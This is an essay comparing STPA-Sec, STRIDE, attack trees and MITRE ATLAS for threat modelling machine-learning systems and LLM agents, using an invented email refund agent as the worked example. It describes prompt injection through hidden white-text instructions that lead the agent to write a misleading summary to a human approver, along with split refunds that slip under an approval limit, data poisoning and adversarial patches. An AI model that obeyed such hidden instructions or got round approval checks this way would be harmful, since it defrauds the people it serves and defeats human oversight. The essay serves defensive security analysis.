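# STPA-Sec compared with STRIDE, attack trees and attack catalogues for finding threats to machine-learning and agent systems

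## The four methods and what a comparison has to decide

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system and what harm would follow, ideally before anyone builds it. Four of the methods engineers use for this start from such different places that the same analyst could produce a different list of attacks with each. With STPA-Sec, the analyst starts from losses that the system's owners cannot accept and works down through the commands that control the system. With STRIDE, the analyst takes a diagram of how data moves through the system and considers six types of threat at each part. With an attack tree, the analyst breaks an attacker's goal into steps. With MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, the analyst checks each entry against the system. Only ATLAS began as a tool for machine learning (ML). The other three come from safety engineering and general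 software security, and people later applied them to ML.

### The systems and three attacks on them

An ML-enabled system gets part of its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. In automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors monitor the road, a trained model estimates whether a collision is coming, and a controller applies the brakes if the driver has not. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide the life of such a model into data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. They draw it as a spiral because data from the running system can be used in the next round of training. An attacker can therefore interfere with the braking by altering what the sensors detect on the road or, months earlier, by altering the data used to train the model.

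A language-model agent is a language model with tools attached. Software gives the model a task as text. The model produces text that specifies a tool and how to use it (search a mailbox, run some code, pay an invoice), and the software carries out the call and returns the result as more text. This repeats until the task is done. Because the model's output turns into actions, an agent's permissions matter at least as much as its accuracy. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists agents as valuable targets for an intruder moving through a network because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

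Adversarial inputs and training-data poisoning are two common attacks on these systems. An attacker crafts an adversarial input, such as an image with slightly altered pixels or a printed pattern held up to a camera, to make a trained model give the wrong output without changing the model itself. In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters examples in the training data, and the model learns a fault from them. MITRE mentions poisoned data under "persistence", its heading for ways of keeping a foothold through restarts and changed passwords. The heading fits because poisoning is hard to clean up.

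Prompt injection is an attack on language models. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as crafting malicious prompts that cause a model to act in unintended ways, often by ignoring parts of its original instructions and following the attacker's. A separate MITRE entry, *Indirect*, covers attacks in which the malicious text sits in a website or database that the model reads as it works. The attacker does not have to type anything into the system, and the user may never see the text. For agents, the indirect form is the more worrying one, since much of what they read comes from strangers.

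### Where each method starts

STPA-Sec comes out of accident research. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Control can fail because a part breaks, but also because working parts interact badly. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on STAMP, and Young and Leveson (2013) extended it to security in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They wanted analysts to stop treating the threat as the immediate cause of a loss and to look at the wider structure that let the system get into a vulnerable state.

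STPA-Sec has its own vocabulary. A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in a bad enough environment. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard when it is given, not given, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong duration. A loss scenario describes how that could happen, including through an attack. Young and Leveson present STPA-Sec as a method to use alongside existing security methods, by a team that includes operations and domain experts as well as security people.

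STRIDE is older and had humbler aims. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, wrote for Microsoft's own product teams, who needed something to go by when they reviewed a design. The name is an acronym for six threat types:

- spoofing, or passing oneself off as another user or system;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, where someone does something illegitimate and can deny it afterwards;
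- information disclosure;
- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, where a user gains rights that he or she should not have.

Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the article revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats, although it stayed out of public view for over a decade.

The article contains no data-flow diagrams, though people now tend to associate them with STRIDE. Microsoft later combined the two into "STRIDE per element", which Shostack (2008) describes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. Engineers draw the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, mark the boundaries where privilege levels change, and then check each element for the threats that tend to affect its type. The pairing of threats with elements came from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of recorded vulnerabilities.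 Shostack says the list reflects the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and he doesn't claim that it applies everywhere. There is no particular reason to assume that a list drawn from the flaws of conventional software in the 2000s will or won't fit a trained model.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the method in print in the same year as STRIDE, though Schneier had filed for a patent on the idea in December 1996. The root of the tree is an attacker's goal, and each node below it is a way of reaching the node above. In Schneier's first example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation, and because any one of these is enough, the root is an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. If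 the analyst assigns a cost to each of the lowest steps, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, so the value at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack in the tree.

An attack tree can only include the costs of attacks that someone thought of, as Schneier acknowledges. His remedy is to pass the tree to someone else for additions, over several months if necessary, and he thinks the work takes a certain mindset and practice. Shostack reports that at Microsoft the advice to "think like an attacker" was meaningless to many engineers, and his version of STRIDE is for people with only a little security expertise. Attack trees and STRIDE therefore differ in what they require of the analyst as well as in the questions they raise about the system, and a study that assigns one team to each method will have trouble separating the effect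 of the method from that of the team. Both remain in use. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe the two together as the foundation of systematic threat analysis and have automated the drawing of attack trees from source code.

ATLAS is the newest of the four and changes the fastest. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, built it with Microsoft and other contributors. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, such as initial access or exfiltration. The first official release had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE,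 2021). MITRE's data file for version 2026.07 also has 16 tactics. In August 2026, EC-Council, a security certification body, reported 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the list has grown to between three and four times its first size.

Some of this growth is very recent. Cunningham (2026) reports on a joint project with industry that added techniques, mitigations and case studies, and the entry on lateral movement, which singles out agents as targets, dates from October 2025. A result obtained with ATLAS therefore applies only to the release used. An analyst who found nothing about agents in the 2021 catalogue could not conclude that later releases also omit them.

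| Method | Starting point | System model | Prompt to the analyst | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Losses that the owners cannot accept | Control structure | How could this command, given, withheld, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration, lead to a loss? | Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with constraints to prevent them |
| STRIDE | Six threat types | Data-flow diagram | Which of the six could affect this element? | List of threats, element by element |
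| Attack tree | One goal of an attacker | None beyond the tree | In what ways could someone achieve this step? | Tree of AND and OR steps, with costs or other values if the analyst adds them |
| MITRE ATLAS | Known attack techniques | None prescribed | Could someone use this technique here? | List of techniques that apply, with related mitigations and cases |

### System-level scenarios and component attacks

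From the table, one might expect STPA-Sec to be good at finding attacks that span the whole system, because it begins with the whole system, and a method that goes through the parts to be good at finding attacks on parts. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) argue roughly this in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. They class the traditional approaches, including procedures that build on attack trees and on STRIDE, as bottom-up, and argue that analysts who take components one at a time overlook the effects of interactions between them.

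But other people who have worked with the methods classify them differently. In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) applied the three methods to a model of a ship and described them all as top-down (CORAS is a risk-analysis method). They chose STRIDE partly because, in their view, it does cover threats that arise between components. An attack tree is also top-down, if the top is what the attacker wants. The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" are therefore not much use here, and the comparison has to look at what analysts wrote down when they used each method. This requires a way to tell the two kinds of finding apart.

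A component attack is one that an analyst can describe fully by what the attacker does to one part, such as a model, a data store or an interface. Copying a model is an example, because its public interface is the only part that the description has to mention. The attacker repeatedly queries the model through that interface and uses the answers as labels to train a second model that mimics the first. (MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, includes ATLAS's description of this attack.)

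A system-level scenario is an attack whose harm depends on how several parts interact, even if each part works as designed. Suppose a website screens posts with a classifier. Posts that the classifier can't label confidently go to human reviewers, and any post that has waited two hours goes live so that ordinary users don't wait forever. An attacker submits ten thousand ambiguous posts, then a harmful one that is also ambiguous. The classifier correctly sends them all to review, the reviewers work at their usual pace, and the harmful post goes live when its two hours run out. An analyst with a data-flow diagram might well note denial of service against the review queue, but that entry would leave out the timer, which causes the delayed post to be published.

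Many cases are harder to classify. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes a vision model to misread what is in front of the camera. Suppose a warehouse camera detects smoke, a smoke alert unlocks the fire doors, and a thief holds up a patch that triggers the detector. If a guard looks at the picture before the doors open, the attack only wastes half a minute of the guard's time. If no human checks the alert, the thief walks in. An analyst using ATLAS would probably record only that a crafted pattern triggers a false detection, which is a component attack. An analyst using STPA-Sec would more likely record an unsafe control action, the unlock command given when there is no fire, and explain it by the absence of any check on the detector. That finding is a system-level scenario. Both findings describe the same attack, so the distinction has to apply to the finding as the analyst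 wrote it, and it depends on whether the missing check is part of the explanation.

The example Sahay and colleagues use to demonstrate STPA-Sec has the same ambiguity. A ship's bridge controller passes the wrong parameters to the engine controller, which then starts a ballast pump with the wrong settings, and the ship may lose its balance. The individual components work well and the vulnerability lies in their interaction, and Sahay and colleagues count finding this kind of vulnerability as a main advantage of the method. But they also allow that an attacker may have modified the parameters. In that case, a STRIDE analyst could write "tampering" next to one data flow and reasonably claim to have found the same problem.

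A comparison has to decide whether analysts who use one method come up with more system-level scenarios than analysts who use another, and which method leads them to component attacks that the others miss. Neither answer is much use without knowing how much effort each method takes. Shostack judges a new method by which existing processes it would improve and how much effort it would take, mostly people's time for training at the start and for the analysis on every project after that. A method that finds three more scenarios in ten times the hours may be worth using for a car's brakes but not for a photo app.

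Few studies have put STPA-Sec and a rival method on the same ML system. Sahay and colleagues treat their ship as a conventional control system, and Yu and colleagues compared STPA-Sec with their own variant of it on a Bluetooth car key. The survey by Qi and colleagues gives indirect evidence of this scarcity. They began with 144 papers that matched a search for STPA or STAMP together with learning-enabled, robotic or autonomous systems, and kept 31, of which only five list security among their concerns. The search stops in 2023 and did not look for comparisons of methods, so the figure is suggestive at best. Only two of the 31 papers, both among those five, model the system's development as well as its operation, although training-data poisoning usually happens during development.

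## One refund agent analysed by all four methods

The refund agent in this example is invented, as are the amounts and the hours its attackers spend. It works for an online shop. It reads each customer's email, looks up the order and, if the claim fits the order, pays a refund through a payment tool. The agent gives the tool an order number, an amount and an account to pay into. The tool pays up to $200 without further checks. For anything larger, the agent summarises the claim for a human approver, who doesn't see the email or the order. If the approver agrees, the tool pays. The agent then writes back to the customer.

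The agent handles each email with no memory of earlier ones. The order record lists what the customer bought and whether the parcel arrived, but the tool writes refunds to a separate payment log. The shop's ordinary security is good. Its connections are encrypted, only staff can edit orders, and the tool blocks a $201 refund that has no approval.

### STPA-Sec

Yu and colleagues divide the method into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, looking for unsafe control actions and working out loss scenarios. In their account, an STPA-Sec analyst writes "vulnerability" where a safety engineer would write "hazard".

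Beginners can get stuck on the losses, because there seems to be no rule for thinking of them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used a simple one when they applied a shortened STPA to an agent that reschedules meetings. They listed the people the agent affects, wrote down what each of them values, and turned each value into a loss. The shop's owner values money. Customers value their privacy and want the refunds due to them. That gives three losses:

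- The shop pays money that it does not owe. The hazards are that the tool pays a refund with no valid claim behind it, and that a large sum leaves the shop before a person has checked the claim.
- A stranger learns private details about a customer. The hazard is that text about one person's order gets into an email to someone else.
- A customer does not get a refund that the shop owes. The hazard is that a valid claim sits in the system with nobody working on it.

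The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint. For large sums, the constraint is that no customer gets more than $200 until a person has checked the claim. The limits already appear mismatched, because the owner's applies to a claim and the tool's applies to a payment.

The refund system has this control structure:

| Controller | Command | Goes to | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
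| Owner | Refund limit and instructions | Agent, approver, payment tool | None in this design |
| Approver | Approve | Payment tool | The agent's summary |
| Agent | Pay refund | Payment tool | Customer's email, order record, result of this payment |
| Agent | Request approval | Approver | Approver's decision |
| Agent | Send reply | Customer | Customer's next email, as a new task |

In a strict control structure, a request for approval would count as feedback because it goes up to the approver. The table lists it as a command because the agent's output determines whether the request is sent, and a missing request can cause a loss.

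Four of these commands handle individual claims. The analyst pairs each one with each of the four ways a command can be unsafe, which gives a table of 16 cells.

| Command | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time | Applied for the wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refund | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing | The agent pays money the shop does not owe, or takes a claim past $200 without approval | The agent pays while the approver is considering a claim for the same item | – |
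| Request approval | A large claim never reaches the approver | The summary is false or leaves out something important | The request goes out after the agent has paid part of the claim | – |
| Send reply | The customer hears nothing and claims again | The reply contains another customer's details | The reply confirms a refund before the approver has decided | – |
| Approve | A valid large claim stays unpaid | The approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe | The approval arrives after the shop has settled the claim another way | The approval stays open after use, and a second payment goes out on it |

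Three cells are blank because a refund, a request and an email are single events. Duration matters more for a command such as braking, which can stop too soon or continue too long. An approval also lasts for a while if the tool keeps it open, so the column still contains one finding that might otherwise have been missed.

The last step is to explain how the entries could come about. Yu and colleagues require scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command, and scenarios in which the command is safe but the system carries it out badly or not at all.

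In the cell about passing $200 without approval, for example, a customer buys five lamps at $200 each, and all five arrive undamaged. Over the next week she sends five emails, each claiming that one lamp arrived broken. Each email starts a new task. Each time, the order record shows that she bought the lamp, the amount is within the limit, and the tool pays. After the fifth refund she has $1,000 and five working lamps, and the approver has seen none of the claims. The agent and the payment tool both worked as designed. The cause is a gap in the feedback column. The log contains the earlier refunds, but neither the agent nor the tool checks it before paying.

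The same cell also covers a case where the customer is honest. A customer with a genuine $1,000 claim asks for the full amount in one email, and the model, which has been told to settle claims quickly, makes five $200 refund calls instead of requesting approval. An analyst can record both cases together because the same constraint prevents them. The tool must add up all refunds on an order and require approval once the total passes $200.

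Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing a constraint like this with software outside the agent that checks every tool call before it runs. In their calendar example, one rule requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event, and another keeps details out of emails to people who should not see them. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and its analyser quickly found ways to leak private data when there were no rules. With the rules in place, it found no violations in the sequences it searched, which were of limited length. For the refund agent, such a rule would also have to keep a running total across emails, or it would not stop the lamp buyer.

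The next cell covers the case in which the approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe. An attacker buys a $3,000 television, receives it, and claims that it never came. The email includes a forged courier notice, or perhaps a line of white text telling the model to describe the parcel as confirmed lost. The agent's summary then reads "Courier confirms loss, refund recommended". The approver reads it carefully and approves. More care would not have helped, because all the approver's information about the claim comes from the agent whose request they are supposed to check. The constraint is that the approver must get the email and the order record directly.

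Lowering the limit instead, so that a person looks at more claims, could make things worse. Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many confirmation requests become habituated to them, so an approver who gets 300 summaries a day will probably approve the television claim too.

The second kind of scenario is useful for analysing the approval that stays open. The approver correctly approves a $300 refund, the connection drops, the agent resends the call, and the tool pays twice. An attacker who notices this can try to trigger it.

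Doshi and colleagues describe a leak that closely resembles the reply containing another customer's details, but involves no attacker. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Listing events, updating one and sending an email are each harmless, but doing them in sequence causes the leak. Doshi and colleagues found it by starting with losses and identifying behaviours that could cause them, without checking each command against each type of unsafe control action. It is less clear whether this approach would reveal an approval that stays open too long.

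### STRIDE

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe STRIDE per element in *Threat Modeling* as Microsoft's engineers used it in 2006. After checking each element, the analyst deals with the threats found and repeats the process until the remaining threats are tolerable. Each threat is the failure of a property the system should have. For instance, spoofing is a failure of authentication, and elevation of privilege is a failure of authorisation.

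The refund agent's data-flow diagram has seven flows, counting each call and its result as one: the customer's email, the reply, the order lookup, the payment call, the summary, the approval and the entry in the payment log. The chart in Hernan and colleagues' article then determines how many cells to check.

| Type of element | In the refund system | Threats to check | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | Customer, approver | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 × 2 = 4 |
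| Processes | Agent, payment tool | All six | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data stores | Order records, payment log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Data flows | Seven | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Total | | | 43 |

Before starting on the cells, the analyst should check the diagram itself. Hernan and colleagues have a rule of thumb that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. In their own example, a sales database at a fictional company, the first draft shows data going in and never coming out, and they treat this as a sign that the diagram is incomplete. The refund diagram breaks the rule twice. Nobody writes the order records, which is easy to explain, since the shop's checkout does that and is outside the diagram. But nobody reads the payment log either, and here the diagram is an accurate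 picture of the design. An analyst who wonders why is one step away from the five lamps, without having looked at a single cell. (Adding a reader would add a flow and bring the total to 46.)

The cells lead to a different set of attacks. "Customer, spoofing" prompts the analyst to think of someone who writes from an address that looks like a customer's and asks for the refund to go to a new account. "Order records, tampering" leads to an employee who marks a friend's parcel as lost. Information disclosure on the reply covers leaked order details. Repudiation by the approver is less obvious but useful, because an approver who works with a fraudster can deny having approved a refund if the log does not record who did.

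Other cells produce no threat worth addressing. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a tiny diagram produces at least 18 threats, most of which turn out not to matter. One example is spoofing the caller of a programming interface that anyone may call. For the refund agent, denial of service on the entry in the payment log is probably another, since nobody reads the log. Going through these cells takes time, but Hernan and colleagues point out that an analyst without a list is limited to what he or she happens to remember that day.

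Prompt injection fits STRIDE's six types badly. Suppose the email with white text arrives. Nobody has tampered with the email, which is exactly as its author wrote it. The sender may be a real customer using her own name, so this is not spoofing of the usual kind, although the text is written to look like an instruction from the shop. Elevation of privilege at the agent is the closest match, because the customer now directs a payment tool she has no right to use. Yet no access control has failed, since customers are allowed to send email and the agent is allowed to read it and make payments. One analyst will record the attack under elevation of privilege, another will record it under tampering, and a third will find the permissions in order and record no threat.

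Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry much about which STRIDE label a threat gets. For example, removing a salesperson from a list could count as either tampering or denial of service, and they simply choose tampering. This advice is sensible for someone who already has the threat in mind, but it doesn't help an analyst who relies on the labels to think of threats. That is one reason several groups have since adapted STRIDE to ML.

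STRIDE per interaction is a variant that treats a sender, a receiver and what passes between them as one unit. The refund diagram has seven such units, one for each flow. For the summary, a per-element analyst has one cell for tampering in transit and a separate cell for someone posing as the approver. The shop encrypts its connections, so the tampering cell looks fine. A per-interaction analyst considers the agent, the summary and the approver together, and is more likely to wonder whether the approver has any reason to trust what the agent wrote. But each unit is still a single exchange, so the analyst can miss the problem with the lamp buyer's five refunds, which repeat the same exchange and are each acceptable on their own.

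### Attack tree

The root of this tree is the attacker's goal, which is to obtain money not owed. The analyst splits each way of reaching that goal into smaller steps until every step is concrete enough to estimate. The analyst also has to set an amount, say $1,000, because otherwise the cheapest attack is a single false claim about a broken mug, and every shop tolerates some fraud that small.

The numbers are an attacker's working hours:

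- Obtain at least $1,000 not owed (OR): 5 hours
  - Split the claim into small refunds (AND): 5 hours
    - Learn the $200 limit from trial claims: 2 hours
    - Order five items at $200 each: 1 hour
    - Write and send five separate claims: 2 hours
  - Get one large claim past the approver (AND): 9 hours
    - Get the agent to write a false summary (OR): 6 hours
      - Hide instructions to the model in an email: 10 hours
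      - Forge a courier's notice of loss: 6 hours
    - Find out what a summary must contain to win approval: 3 hours
  - Take over another customer's refund (AND): 24 hours
    - Get into the customer's mailbox: 20 hours
    - Have the refund paid into a new account: 4 hours
  - Steal the payment tool's credentials: 60 hours

Schneier's rule for costs also works for hours, and the analyst applies it from the bottom of the tree up. Splitting the claim takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 hours. A false summary takes 6 hours, the smaller of 10 and 6, so the approver branch takes 6 + 3 = 9. The root's value is the smallest of 5, 9, 24 and 60, which is 5. The attack that takes the fewest hours is therefore splitting the claim for the five lamps.

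The 5 is not a figure to trust much, but the tree shows what would change it. If the shop buys a filter that makes hidden instructions ten times harder to get through, the 10 becomes 100 but the root stays at 5. If the payment tool instead adds up refunds on each order, the attacker needs five orders under five names. That might bring the branch to 15 hours, which would raise the root to 9. The quickest path would then be the forged courier's notice, which would work just as well on a tired human clerk.

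A thief also considers how much money each attack brings in. The lamps bring in $1,000 for 5 hours of work, or $200 an hour. The $3,000 television takes 9 hours, or about $333 an hour, so a patient attacker would start with the television even though it ranks second in the tree.

The attack tree lacks two of the findings from the other methods. The leaked order details are missing because obtaining private data is a different attacker goal, which would need its own tree. The approval that pays twice would fit under the root, but the analyst has to think of it unaided.

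### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's data file for ATLAS release 2026.07 tags each technique with the kinds of system it concerns, such as "Agentic AI" or "Enterprise", and with a maturity level (Feasible, Demonstrated or, for the most mature, Realized). These tags can help the analyst decide which techniques apply, but they can also mislead. Impersonation clearly applies to a shop that takes refund claims by email, but it has only the "Enterprise" tag, so an analyst who filters for "Agentic AI" will miss it.

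These are the entries that apply most directly:

| ATLAS technique | Use against the refund agent | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | The arrival of an email starts the agent, and the email contains instructions | Demonstrated |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The shop's inbox accepts text, and pictures of invoices, from anyone | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | A customer reaches the payment tool through the agent | Demonstrated |
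| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Someone plants false data in the order records | Feasible |
| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Instructions in an email make the summary look trustworthy | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The reply contains other customers' details | Realized |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | A thief finds the payment tool's key in the agent's settings | Demonstrated |
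| Impersonation | Someone poses as a customer | Realized |
| Financial Harm | The shop loses money | Realized |

The attack catalogue has several entries for prompt injection, which does not fit properly into any STRIDE category. It is also more specific than STRIDE, as MITRE describes malicious instructions inside images and invoices that a system scans for text, and the refund agent would receive many invoices. Other entries can be ruled out quickly. The agent has no memory for an attacker to poison, and it cannot be trapped by a malicious website because it does not browse.

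The entry on trusted output comes close to describing the misled approver. It covers attackers who use prompts to make parts of a model's response look reliable, and one variant is a correct citation of a document that the attacker supplied, much like the courier's notice. But the entry covers only what an attacker can do to the text, not the design flaw that the approver sees nothing else. MITRE's matching safeguard, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, recommends that a person approve an agent's actions, with light oversight for minor tasks and more for serious ones. The refund agent already follows this advice, which includes no requirement about what the approver sees.

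None of the techniques numbered T0048 to T0115, which include the entries on agents' tools, covers the case of the five lamps. Two safeguards address similar problems. One, which MITRE added on 31 July 2026, recommends limits on an agent's tool calls and "downstream spending" across a whole workflow. This would stop a model that splits one email's claim into five payments, but not the lamp buyer, whose five emails start five workflows. The other limits how many requests a user may send, but five emails in a week would probably fall within that limit.

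This gap exists partly because ATLAS lists attacks on AI, and the lamp buyer is committing ordinary refund fraud. MITRE (2026) has a separate fraud catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which it released in April for financial institutions. Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data* lists F3's seven tactics. ATLAS also has five of them, such as initial access, but not Positioning or Monetization. An analyst of a system that pays out money would benefit from checking both catalogues, but needs some understanding of the problem to know that F3 is relevant.

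A catalogue entry has one practical advantage over a line in an analyst's own table, because other people may already have built the attack. Cunningham reports that the project behind the recent additions to ATLAS has begun writing code to imitate attacks on AI systems, and that prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot is among the first scenarios. A shop could eventually run such an attack on its own agent, but it would have to write its own test for the split claim.

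### What prompts each finding

The next table shows where, if anywhere, each method would lead the analyst to the main findings.

| Finding | STPA-Sec | STRIDE per element | Attack tree | ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim split into five refunds | "Pay refund" given, with no feedback on earlier refunds | No cell, but nobody reads the log | Branch of the root | No technique found |
| Approver misled by the summary | "Approve" given, with the summary as only feedback | Tampering, on a loose reading | Branch of the root | Trusted-output entry |
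| Instructions hidden in an email | Possible cause in several scenarios | Elevation of privilege, on a loose reading | One step | Several entries |
| Forged sender | Possible cause in several scenarios | Spoofing of the customer | Only if someone thinks of it | Impersonation |
| Altered order record | False feedback to the agent | Tampering with a data store | Only if someone thinks of it | Data-poisoning entry |
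| Private details in a reply | "Send reply" given | Information disclosure | Needs another tree | Exfiltration entry |
| Approval that pays twice | "Approve" applied for too long | No clear cell | Only if someone thinks of it | No close match |

A skilled analyst could find most of these threats with any of the four methods. Someone who has worked in a returns department, for example, would think of the split claim almost immediately, whichever method they used. The methods prompt analysts to ask different questions, so they differ in what someone without that experience is likely to miss. With STPA-Sec, the analyst asks what a controller needs to know before giving a command, which leads fairly directly to the missing total and the approver's single source. But STPA-Sec gives no special reason to think of white text in an email, and an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection could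 fill in all 16 cells and write only "the model misreads the claim" as the cause. ATLAS leads fairly directly to the white text but gives no special reason to think of the missing total or the approver's single source.

The table cannot show how often real analysts would miss a threat. An analyst who fills in the STPA-Sec cells before drawing the attack tree already knows about the lamps and will include them. Analysts could also disagree about what counts as the same finding, such as whether "tampering with the summary" matches "approver misled by the summary", so a fair comparison needs rules for matching findings.

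### STRIDE on each component and on the attack path

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) argues that a multi-step attack looks compliant when the analyst applies STRIDE to each component of an agent system, but not when the analyst applies it to the attack path. (Schneider is a security practitioner who reviews agent systems, not the Schneier known for attack trees.) His real-world case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. He also gives a short review of an imaginary email assistant, in which the inbox, the document search, the model and the tools each pass. The review is an illustration, and he reports no trial with other analysts, but his claim is specific enough to try on the refund agent.

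In the split claim, every component works correctly. The sender is the real customer, the order records are correct, the agent pays only for items on the order, the tool enforces its limit, and the log is complete. An analyst can check all 43 cells and find nothing wrong with any of the five refunds.

Hidden instructions support Schneider's argument less well. In his imaginary review, the model passes because only authorised people can access it and its system prompt (its standing instructions), and because it gives users no privileges directly. This reads elevation of privilege narrowly. The cell can equally cover an outsider who gets the agent to do something the outsider has no right to do, and a reviewer who knows about prompt injection would fail the agent on it, so the pass depends at least as much on the reviewer as on STRIDE.

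Hernan and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledged in 2006 that they could not show that components which are each immune to spoofing stay immune when combined, and that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined. They also advised analysts not to get too caught up in tracing follow-up consequences. That advice keeps a review of 43 cells manageable, but it also discourages the analyst from following an email through the agent and the summary to the approver, which is the path where the problem with the television arises.

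The part of the claim about paths is true but less helpful than it sounds. If the analyst treats the five emails and five payments as one event, elevation of privilege is obvious, because the customer has obtained $1,000 that only the approver may release. But the analyst has to group the payments first, and none of the six threat types gives a reason to do that. Schneider's own workflow finds paths by a different method. He picks each point where an attacker could introduce malicious content, follows a concrete story through the system from there, and turns the worst stories into attack trees. Starting from malicious content would lead him straight to the white text. The lamp buyer's emails contain no such content, only five ordinary but false complaints. He does list sequences of legitimate tool calls with an unauthorised result among the attacks he worries about, so he might well find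 hers, but he would have to think of it before he could use STRIDE to classify it.

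## How to count and match findings from different methods

The four analyses of the refund agent gave an STPA-Sec table with 13 filled cells, a STRIDE chart with 43 cells to check, an attack tree with nine lowest steps and a list of nine ATLAS techniques. These numbers count different things, so STRIDE's 43 cells don't mean it found the most threats. A filled STPA-Sec cell is an unsafe command, which can have many causes. A STRIDE cell is a question about whether a threat exists, and the answer is often no. The lowest step of an attack tree is usually only part of an attack. For example, ordering five lamps harms nobody until the buyer lies about them. An ATLAS entry is a technique, and a single attack can use several.

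Suppose an attacker writes from an address that looks like a customer's, hides an instruction in white text, and gets the agent to pay $200 into a new account. An analyst using ATLAS could record five entries: Impersonation, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Financial Harm. With STRIDE, the same attack would probably be two threats, spoofing of the customer and elevation of privilege at the agent. The STPA-Sec table has one cell for the agent paying money that the shop does not owe, and this attack is one possible cause of that payment. The same cell also covers the lamp buyer and the employee who marks a friend's parcel as lost, so counting cells would treat three different attacks as one.

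Double counting can also happen within a single method. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) explains that STRIDE comes with 12 trees of template threats, and that some of the trees refer to others. For example, the tree for tampering with a data flow refers to the tree for spoofing, so an analyst who works through both may record the same attack twice.

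The total number of threats found also doesn't show how many are valid. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), pairs of students analysed a home monitoring system. One pair submitted 70 threats and another submitted eight, but each list contained seven valid ones.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with one written description of the system, which nobody changes once the analysts have begun. The description should be text, because drawing a data-flow diagram or a control structure is part of the method under test. It also has to include the system's defences. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), participants judge a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus. In one bogus threat, an attacker with no privileges submits code to a GitHub repository. Mbaka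 and Tuma explain that this threat is bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules to prevent it. That is true only if the owner has set the rules, so an analyst needs to know whether they are on.

Each method needs several randomly assigned teams that use no other method. This stops people from carrying findings over from one method to another and helps even out differences in skill. The two student pairs with seven valid threats both used STRIDE per element, yet one pair's list was nearly ten times as accurate as the other's.

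The teams should also have equal time. A short limit favours methods that need little preparation, because a team that spends its first three hours defining losses and modelling a control structure may have no findings by then. The organisers can set a long limit and have analysts record the time of each finding, so that the results can also be compared at earlier cut-offs.

The analysts then write each finding in a common form, with fields for the attacker's action, the affected part, the path from the action to the harm, and the loss. Mbaka and Tuma's students used a template in the 2022 experiment, but it included the STRIDE category and the type of diagram element, which would mean little to an STPA-Sec team. The analysts should fill in the form themselves, because an organiser might add a step they had not thought of. Incomplete forms should not count as valid findings. At least one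 student team in each group listed many threat categories without a description or an assumption, and Mbaka and Tuma marked these as false.

Here are four findings about the refund agent in this form:

| Method | Attacker's action | Affected part | Path | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Sends five false claims for $200 each | Payment tool | Nothing adds up earlier refunds, so the approver sees none of the claims | Shop pays $1,000 it does not owe |
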